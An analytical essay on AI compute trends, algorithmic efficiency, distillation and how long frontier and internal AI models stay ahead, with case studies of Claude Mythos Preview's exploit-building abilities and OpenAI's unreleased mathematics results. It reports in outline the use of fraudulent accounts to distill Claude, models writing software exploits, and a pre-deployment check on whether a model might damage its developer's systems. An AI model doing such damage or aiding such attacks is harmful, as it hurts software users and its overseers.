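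DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, a language model from 2018, with only 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Counting DistilBERT's compute alone would wrongly suggest that training had become 33 times more efficient.

Distillation lets a developer's models do more than its own chips would allow, because another company's chips, possibly in another country, have already done part of the work. Researchers disagree about whether to include distilled models when they measure progress. Ho and colleagues left them out in 2025 because the compute behind them is partly hidden, though developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Scher included them because anyone trying to catch up will use whatever models already exist. His choice makes more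 sense for estimating how fast an ability will spread.

Distillation is much less useful for surpassing the strongest existing model than for matching it. If that model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a developer can use it to train a model of similar ability with less compute. But as Epoch AI notes, this doesn't let the developer train a more capable model with 10²⁵ FLOP of its own.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models in violation of its terms of service and regional access restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method, which leading companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their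 own models.

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek's share would be 750 million tokens, or 0.005% of the text it used to pretrain V3. That much text couldn't have replaced pretraining, but it could have helped with later stages. DeepSeek trained R1 on only about 800,000 examples between its two main rounds of reinforcement learning. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek reportedly targeted Claude's reasoning.

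Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved. DeepSeek said earlier that the OpenAI answers in its training data came in with ordinary web pages, but that wouldn't explain fraudulent accounts. Researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese developers have kept up, and Anson Ho agrees.

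### Two years without new chips

Suppose a company gets no new chips for two years, and its largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP at both the start and the end of that period. Its effective compute then grows only through better methods. The table shows how much it grows at three of the published rates. The third column gives the time physical compute would take to grow as much at the usual fivefold a year. The last two columns are for a follower that wants to match the company's original model using a cluster like the one that trained V3.

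| Yearly rate | Growth in effective compute over two years | Equivalent chip growth | Compute to match the original model | Time on V3's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 | 1.4 years | 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 160 days |
| 16× | 256 | 3.4 years | 3.9×10²³ FLOP | 6 days |
| 60× | 3,600 | 5.1 years | 2.8×10²² FLOP | 10 hours |

Scher measured the 60× rate among models that were catching up, so it may not apply to the leading company. The developers of those models knew that the ability was possible, often knew roughly how to get it, and could learn from the outputs of models that already had it, an advantage the leading company doesn't have. If the rate did apply to the leading company, a two-year freeze on chips would hardly matter, since better methods would make up for five years of normal growth.

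Judging by the scores of leading models, 60× a year also looks too high for the frontier. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67. If physical compute had grown fivefold a year and efficiency 60-fold, effective compute would have grown 300-fold a year. With their average k, the models should then have improved by 0.168 × ln 300 ≈ 0.96 points a year, well above the observed range. That range fits efficiency gains of about 3× to 11× a year. This check relies on the same three Llama families and assumes that compute grew fivefold a year. If the leading developers' training compute had not grown at all, an improvement of 0.55 points a year would imply efficiency gains of about 26× a year.

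Even a rate measured at the frontier might not hold if compute stopped growing. All these estimates come from years in which training runs kept getting larger, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured gain came from that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which better methods help only if a developer has enough compute to use them. In that case, once compute stops growing, ability eventually stops improving too, however good the methods become.

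On the other hand, a company without new chips could still do larger training runs for a while by taking chips from experiments and customers. It could also discover a method as valuable as reasoning training, and a steady yearly rate wouldn't predict that. For the leading company, a ninefold gain over two years seems a reasonable starting assumption, but 3,600-fold seems too high.

The higher rates are more relevant to the followers. At 16× a year, a developer with V3's 2,048 chips could match the original model in six days of training, and a government that monitored only large clusters would probably miss the training run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3× to 60×, points out that governments would have to keep lowering any compute threshold meant to catch dangerous models. Eventually the threshold would cover clusters too small and numerous to monitor.

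## How can ability jump without a matching jump in chips, and how long do the methods stay secret?

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress averages periods of slow progress with sudden jumps from a single new method. Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, was one of those methods. Epoch AI found that the best models trained without it gained about 6 points a year on its Capabilities Index, while the best models since o1 have gained 14. On the slower trend, models would reach a score of 150 in mid-2027, but OpenAI's GPT-5 reached it in August 2025.

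### Why a new kind of training is cheap at first

Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Suppose a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the later stages. Tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million. With reasoning training, tripling the later stages would help at least as much and cost an extra $4 million.

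Scaling up the later stages is cheap only while they are small. Each tripling costs three times as much as the one before, so the second costs $12 million, the third $36 million and the fifth $324 million, which is close to the cost of tripling the pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for these later stages tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending on them would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months.

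With the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning training, $20 million plus $2 million buys performance that used to cost $202 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data, and the gain varies a lot between benchmarks.

OpenAI seems to have used the saving in GPT-5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to keep up the pattern. Epoch's speculative estimate is 6.6×10²⁵, about a fifteenth of that. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, yet it scored 150 on the ECI, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5.

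Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to build a still better model by giving one as large as GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. The new training needed many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and practice problems that take a while to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

OpenAI's computing was still growing fast. Its spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An outsider who counted its chips would have seen that growth, but would have been wrong to assume that its next main model would come from a larger training run. The same mistake was possible with other companies. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, whereas fivefold growth a year would have taken them to 56 times.

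Epoch expected the shortcut to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. But developers were still getting large gains from later training in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that "every gain comes from post-training". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests how well models find known security flaws, ahead of two of the strongest American models. An outsider who estimated pretraining compute from parameters and tokens, as people did for V3, would get the same figure for both GLM models.

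### Several developers draw level

Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point", when reasoning training was so cheap that any company with a strong pretrained model could briefly catch up with o1. He predicted that this would soon end as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

The first half of the argument fits the Epoch AI scores well. Between December 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic released reasoning models that scored between 136 and 143. DeepSeek's R1 scored 140, four points above the preview of o1 that OpenAI had released four months earlier. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much.

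After that, Chinese developers took longer to pass each new OpenAI model. Alibaba was the first to score above the full version of o1, in July 2025, seven months after o1's release. Chinese developers took nine months to pass o3 and eight to pass GPT-5. So Amodei was right that the close match wouldn't last, but if he meant that few companies would go on making good reasoning models, he was wrong, since Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all did. He put it better in an interview with ChinaTalk, where he predicted that many companies would make models of DeepSeek's quality cheaply while the leaders, probably including DeepSeek, spent far more on stronger ones.

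*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, for SemiAnalysis) describes a recurring cycle in which a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks) and tests the models of each era on that era's benchmarks. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model, o1-preview. In the agent era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

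They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence for that trend, particularly since the latest figure depends on which closed model the count starts from. Their 8.5 months for o1-preview is twice the ECI's figure, because on their benchmarks the original R1 fell short and only its May 2025 update caught up. By the time an open-weight model has matched the first model of an era, the leading companies have released several better ones.

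### Compute spent on the answer

Ability can also rise after training. A reasoning model can write a longer chain of reasoning, check its work or start again after a failure, all of which takes compute when the model answers. In February 2025, RAND described this as a new scaling law alongside the one for training.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by the length of the hacking tasks they complete with 50% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, with no change in the model's parameters or training compute.

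The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at attacking a simulated company network. For a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to

2 × (37×10⁹) × 10⁸ = 7.4×10¹⁸ FLOP,

leaving out the work of relating each token to earlier ones. This is about 1/450,000 of the compute that went into training V3. No one watching a data center could notice a single attempt of that size, though it may be the difference between a model that fails and one that succeeds.

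Chips matter again when someone wants to do this on a large scale. Running 450,000 such attempts would take as much compute as training V3 did. A company with more chips can therefore get more out of the same model. Analysts would have to look for that advantage in inference capacity, because a list of training runs won't show it.

### How methods get out

Leading companies used to publish much more about their models. Pilz and colleagues point out that in 2019 OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2, while its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Companies began to withhold these details for commercial reasons and because they worried about misuse. Pilz and colleagues thought at the time that improvements in efficiency spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

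OpenAI kept o1's training method to itself too, but some clues were public. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier published a paper on rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning and had hired the researcher Noam Brown, which both pointed toward reasoning models. By the middle of 2024, every major developer was publishing research on using more compute to answer. Someone who read those papers and followed the hiring would have had a better idea of what was coming than someone who counted chips. Four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek published a complete, working method.

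In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho adds gossip between researchers and reconstruction from public information to the list of routes. He also suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which companies put serious effort into something once another company has shown that it can be done. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

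A company that learns a rival's method can't match the rival right away. Ho points out that even a company that understood the method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, so even with copying, they evidently still have to find out what works.

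Methods can also reach the leading companies by most of these routes. Researchers leave those companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic can also hire people away from competitors, because they pay junior scientists around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. When DeepSeek publishes a paper and a model's parameters, its competitors can study them too. RAND noted that companies with hundreds of thousands of chips could use DeepSeek's discoveries to train stronger models, unless they had already made the same discoveries and kept them secret.

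Training on a rival's outputs, by contrast, mostly helps the company that is behind. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass much of its reasoning ability to another model. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Ho guesses that such distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but doesn't close it. A student model still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

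### Wider access and a higher frontier

When an improvement leaks, followers can do what only the leader could do before. Pilz and colleagues describe this as the access effect. Followers don't necessarily get closer to the leader, because the leader's own models improve too (the performance effect).

Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower trains with 10²⁵, and some dangerous ability takes 2×10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. A method that triples efficiency raises the leader to 3×10²⁶, which is enough for the ability. The follower needs that method and two more improvements of the same size, which would bring it to 2.7×10²⁶. If the leader uses all three as well, it has 2.7×10²⁷, still ten times the follower's effective compute. If the leader keeps the third one secret, the follower stays at 9×10²⁵, too little for the ability, and the leader has thirty times as much.

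Followers can catch up on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between AI systems. Ho warns against reading much into such rankings, because most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. In trading or litigation, by contrast, a slightly better model may win most of the time, so even a small lead stays valuable.

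The company with the most compute normally gets the most from a new method, but reasoning training was an exception for a while. OpenAI couldn't yet apply it to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so a good part of its advantage in chips went unused, while DeepSeek's V3 was already strong enough for the method to work well. This probably explains much of why DeepSeek got so close in January 2025.

### How long a lead lasts

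The time open-weight models take to match closed ones gives a rough idea of how long an advantage lasts. It is rough because developers of open-weight models usually have fewer chips as well as less knowledge of the newest methods, and both contribute to the lag.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier frontier models and found the last date on which the frontier was not clearly better. This test was generous, since the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of simulated rescorings. Requiring a higher score outright raised the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain at 14 points a year. Six or seven months therefore seems a better estimate than four of how long open-weight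 models take to catch up to a given frontier model.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI, 2023–2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 in hacking tasks | 5.7 |
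| Cloutier and colleagues | Open-weight and closed models as agents | 4.8 to 6 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, but in the long simulated attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, though they are closer to what a real attacker would have to do.

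Estimates of the lag differ in large part because they use different tests. Open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The estimates also depend on when the gap is measured, since it is smallest just after a strong open-weight release and grows until the next one. All the estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true lag behind the best existing model is longer.

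A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but hadn't reached users.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

After R1, anyone who followed AI knew that a Chinese company could come close to the leaders. In 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16.

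Seventeen days before V4's release, Ho forecast that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't make up the difference, and that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in two or three years. The larger version, V4-Pro, was consistent with that forecast. It scored 149 on the ECI, about level with GPT-5 from the previous August, while OpenAI's best model, released a day before V4, scored 162. Moonshot and Z.ai already had models slightly better than V4-Pro.

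V4-Pro was remarkable mainly for its low price. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time.

Kimi K3 caused more excitement. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objected in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks and that none was a serious test of mathematics. On Epoch's FrontierMath, which is a serious test of mathematics, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

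Before K3 had an ECI score, scaling01 guessed 156 to 157, another commentator 157 to 158, and scaling01's readers 158 to 159. The first partial results gave 155.5, and by September the score was 157.3. The guesses were good, but people made them after seeing Moonshot's results, so they show skill at interpreting a release more than at predicting one.

A fairer test is a rule that needs no knowledge of the model at all. Since Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, one could simply expect a new Chinese model to match the best score from seven months before its release:

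| Model | Release | Best score seven months earlier | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 128.8 | 133.1 | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130.0 | 139.7 | +9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 150.0 | 149.2 | −0.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 150.3 | 152.0 | +1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.1 | 157.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.1 | 155.2 | +0.1 |

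For the four models from 2026, the rule is off by at most 2.3 points, which is within the error range of the scores. Nobody could have used the rule in exactly this form, because the scores date from September 2026 and the average wasn't available when V3 and R1 came out. But an official who planned in early 2026 for a lag of about seven months would have had no reason to be surprised by any of the four models.

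Many people were startled anyway. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had "rocked the internet" by matching models like Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent. But it scored almost six points below Opus 4.8 on the ECI, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged it less capable in cybersecurity. Even in August, a specialist in open models admitted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) to some denial and to wondering how the Chinese companies kept doing it.

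R1, the only model in the table released just after a new kind of training appeared, is also the only one that the seven-month rule misses badly. It scored almost ten points above the rule's prediction, as much as the frontier now gains in eight months. Someone who relied on the rule would probably be surprised in the same way by the next method that takes as little compute to adopt as reasoning training did in its first months.

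## How far ahead of the public are the models inside AI companies?

The next such method may already be part of a model that only one company's employees can use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the think tank IAPS, explains that AI companies first use their strongest models internally, for weeks or months of testing and refinement. During that time, outsiders can test only the older models.

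The internal lead is how far a company's best internal model is ahead of the best public one, in time or measured ability. To measure it in days, an analyst has to choose a start date and an end date. The four dates that matter most are when employees first use a model, when the public learns that it exists, when the company publishes test results, and when anyone can buy access. These can be months apart.

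### Four dates for Claude Mythos Preview

All four dates are known for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees begin using an early version | February 24 | 0 |
| A leak reveals the model | March 26 | 30 |
| Anthropic announces it and publishes test results | April 7 | 42 |
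| Anthropic releases a model of the same class to everyone | June 9 | 105 |

The first date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests. Anthropic saw during training that the model would probably be very capable. Before giving employees wide access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its own systems, which it had not done with any earlier model.

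The public learned about the model by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible because its publishing software made new files public by default. In one, a draft announcement, Anthropic said it had finished training a model that was larger than its Opus series, previously its largest, and far ahead of all others in cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with some customers, so a few outsiders had known about it before March 26. Without the leak, most people would have learned of the model 12 days later, when Anthropic announced it.

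On April 7, Anthropic published its results but did not put the model on general sale. Its Project Glasswing program gave access to selected organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Claude Fable 5, which went on sale on June 9, was a different model. Anthropic sold it to the public with safeguards and offered Glasswing partners a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so June 9 is a reasonable date for when the public got that level of general ability. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that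 customers got Fable 5 back on July 1. Counting from first internal use to lasting public access therefore gives 127 days, of which the government caused the last 19.

The gap is longer than 127 days for hacking, because when Fable 5's safeguards detect a request related to cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Ordinary customers could therefore use Fable 5 to write software in June, but not for hacking.

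The starting date is also somewhat unclear, because employees received an early version on February 24 and Anthropic kept improving it. The UK's AISI tested two versions and found the later one clearly stronger, so Anthropic's staff probably didn't have the April model's full abilities for all 42 days.

### What the model could do

Attackers need to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers never intended. Anthropic's most striking results were about exploits. It gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6, its previous best model, had discovered in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview had five attempts per group to write an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. In earlier work with the same flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

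Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Almost all its successes used the same two flaws, which it picked out even when it started from a different crash. When the researchers removed those two, it still outperformed the older models. It exploited four flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test was easier than a real attack because the researchers had removed the sandbox that normally isolates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer.

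Outside testers found a smaller but clear improvement. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model had to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. It also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The later version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

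### What outsiders had expected

AISI is a useful gauge of informed expectations because it had been measuring this kind of progress for years. It tracks the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the two rates imply growth by factors of

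2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9.

So AISI's forecast for the following year had roughly doubled in three months. AISI made the second estimate in the same month that Anthropic's employees started using Mythos Preview. That model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later beat both trends substantially, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI can't say by how much Mythos Preview beat them, because the model solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI also doesn't know whether the two models mark a faster trend or a one-time jump.

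The public could already see that models were getting better at hacking. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February. That month, OpenAI rated one of its models "high" for cybersecurity for the first time. Anthropic had already caught a Chinese state-backed group using its coding tool to break into companies and government agencies, in a campaign against about 30 organizations. An official who had followed this news would have expected better hacking models in 2026, though probably not one this good by April.

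In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to measure the jump. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

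Epoch also found that people disagreed about Mythos Preview partly because some testers had used the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Models were also already scoring near the maximum on several popular benchmarks, so a much better model could hardly score higher.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Among 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's main advantage in finding flaws was probably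 fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

### Was it the secrecy or the jump?

Anthropic kept the model's test results private for 42 days. If Epoch's central estimate is right, someone who extended the trend would have expected a model this good at building exploits in about November 2026, seven months after the announcement. Even the low end of Epoch's range, three months, is twice as long as the results were kept private. Publishing everything in February would have given officials six more weeks to react, but they would still have been surprised.

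A steady delay between internal use and release wouldn't cause much surprise. Analysts draw their trends through release dates, so if every company always waited six weeks, the trend line would sit six weeks late and still predict the next release correctly. Secrecy causes surprise when the delay changes, or when a company releases a model far above the trend line.

Size may explain part of the jump. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, allowing for the time since earlier models and companies' renewed ability to train larger ones, though he adds that this renewed ability was effectively a trend break itself. The leaked draft described the model as larger than Opus and expensive to run, which supports him on size. For two years companies had been getting more out of reasoning training than out of bigger models, even as they kept buying chips. An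 analyst who counted those chips could have inferred that a much larger model was possible, but not that Anthropic would train one that winter.

Anthropic hasn't published Mythos Preview's training compute, so the argument is hard to test. The model scored above the company's earlier trend on Anthropic's own benchmark index, though with large error bars. Anthropic credited specific advances by human researchers, which it would not describe publicly, but both explanations could be true.

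### Mathematics

AI companies have good reasons to keep quiet about hacking, but they like to announce mathematical results, often from models that nobody outside the company can use.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. A few weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5, a different model. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, noted that customers would not get the model that was better at mathematics for months. The experimental model may not have been a better product, since it could have been slow, expensive or poor at other work. But anyone who tested GPT-5 to judge how good OpenAI's models were at mathematics would have underestimated them.

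Mathematicians had reason to distrust such announcements. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about, and the vice president deleted his post.

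In a challenge called First Proof, eleven mathematicians chose ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first claimed six solutions from an unreleased model, then said it had probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*.

Then the results became much more important:

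| Result | Announced | Was the model public? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | July 2025 | No |
| Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | May 20, 2026 | No |
| Ten results on long-standing problems | Early August 2026 | No; OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, about five weeks later |
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | September 8, 2026 | No |
| Several hundred results | October 6, 2026 | No; it was the Navier–Stokes model |

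The unit-distance conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample "shook the mathematical world", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. OpenAI came across it while evaluating a model still in development, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Bloom helped verify the counterexample. When the ten results followed in August, he called them "big news" and ranked them above the counterexample. Bloom, one of the field's best-informed skeptics, had gone from correcting OpenAI to vouching for its results in ten months.

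A recent release doesn't mean the public has caught up, because a company can release a strong model every few months and still always have a better one internally. On September 8, OpenAI announced that a model it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. The model proved that in three dimensions they can. Astra, the model behind the August results, was itself new on the market that week, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the Navier–Stokes effort to September 1, so OpenAI was apparently using its next model before, or just as, the public got Astra.

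Part of that lead may come from hardware. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes together. Few customers could afford to do the same even if OpenAI sold them the model.

The October results can't be explained that way. OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt had produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Anyone could already buy that much computing through ChatGPT Pro, but customers didn't have access to the model, which OpenAI said it was still working to release.

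OpenAI counted 372 results, and Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, counted 722 papers. She compared the mood among mathematicians to the anxiety software engineers had felt for months. The speed and number of the results were new, but by then mathematicians had less reason to be surprised than in May, since OpenAI had told them twice in ten weeks that it had unreleased models solving famous problems.

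Forecasters have done better at predicting the scores of models that the public can see. Epoch AI found that in a survey about progress in 2025, the median forecast was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research. Most respondents were early in their AI careers, and many were worried about AI's risks. Their success is encouraging for anyone extrapolating from published scores, but this method can't show what a company has not yet tested in public.

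### A large lead or a small one?

Acharya and Delaney think the lead is large enough to matter for national security. They argue that systems considerably ahead of the public ones increasingly stay hidden inside companies, and that these hidden systems are the first to gain dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Mythos Preview, announced after they wrote, fits their description well.

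The Mythos Preview case also suggests that companies' leads over the public may grow. Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as its main reason for holding it back, and spent the next two months improving its safeguards. The more dangerous a model is, the more of this work a company has to do before release. Cost can also delay a release. The leaked draft described Mythos Preview as expensive to run, and Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use when it came out.

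Competition pushes companies to release models sooner. A model that only employees use brings in no revenue directly, and its advantage over rivals shrinks every month. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models at four months, so a company that waited much longer might find something nearly as good available for free. Anthropic evidently felt this pressure. It chose to release Fable 5 quickly instead of first refining safeguards that it knew would block some harmless requests.

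Rivals also reached similar abilities soon after Anthropic did. GPT-5.5, on the market by May, matched the early version of Mythos Preview on many tests and completed AISI's 32-step attack just as often, in 3 of 10 attempts. In August, Z.ai reported that its open-weight GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, slightly more than the 83% Mythos Preview scored in April. That comparison makes GLM-5.3 look stronger than it was, because CyberGym scores are close to the practical maximum and Epoch's broader evidence showed the model still six or seven months behind. Even so, Anthropic could not have kept this general kind of hacking ability to itself for years.

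The usual pace of progress gives a rough idea of what these delays are worth. The best public models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, 42 days are worth

14 × 42/365 ≈ 1.6 points,

and 105 days are worth about 4 points. The first figure is smaller than the margin of error on many models' scores. The second is half the average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. For a model on the usual trend, then, an internal lead of six weeks is hardly noticeable, and one of three and a half months is modest. For a model as far above the trend as Mythos Preview was at building exploits, the same number of days hides much more.

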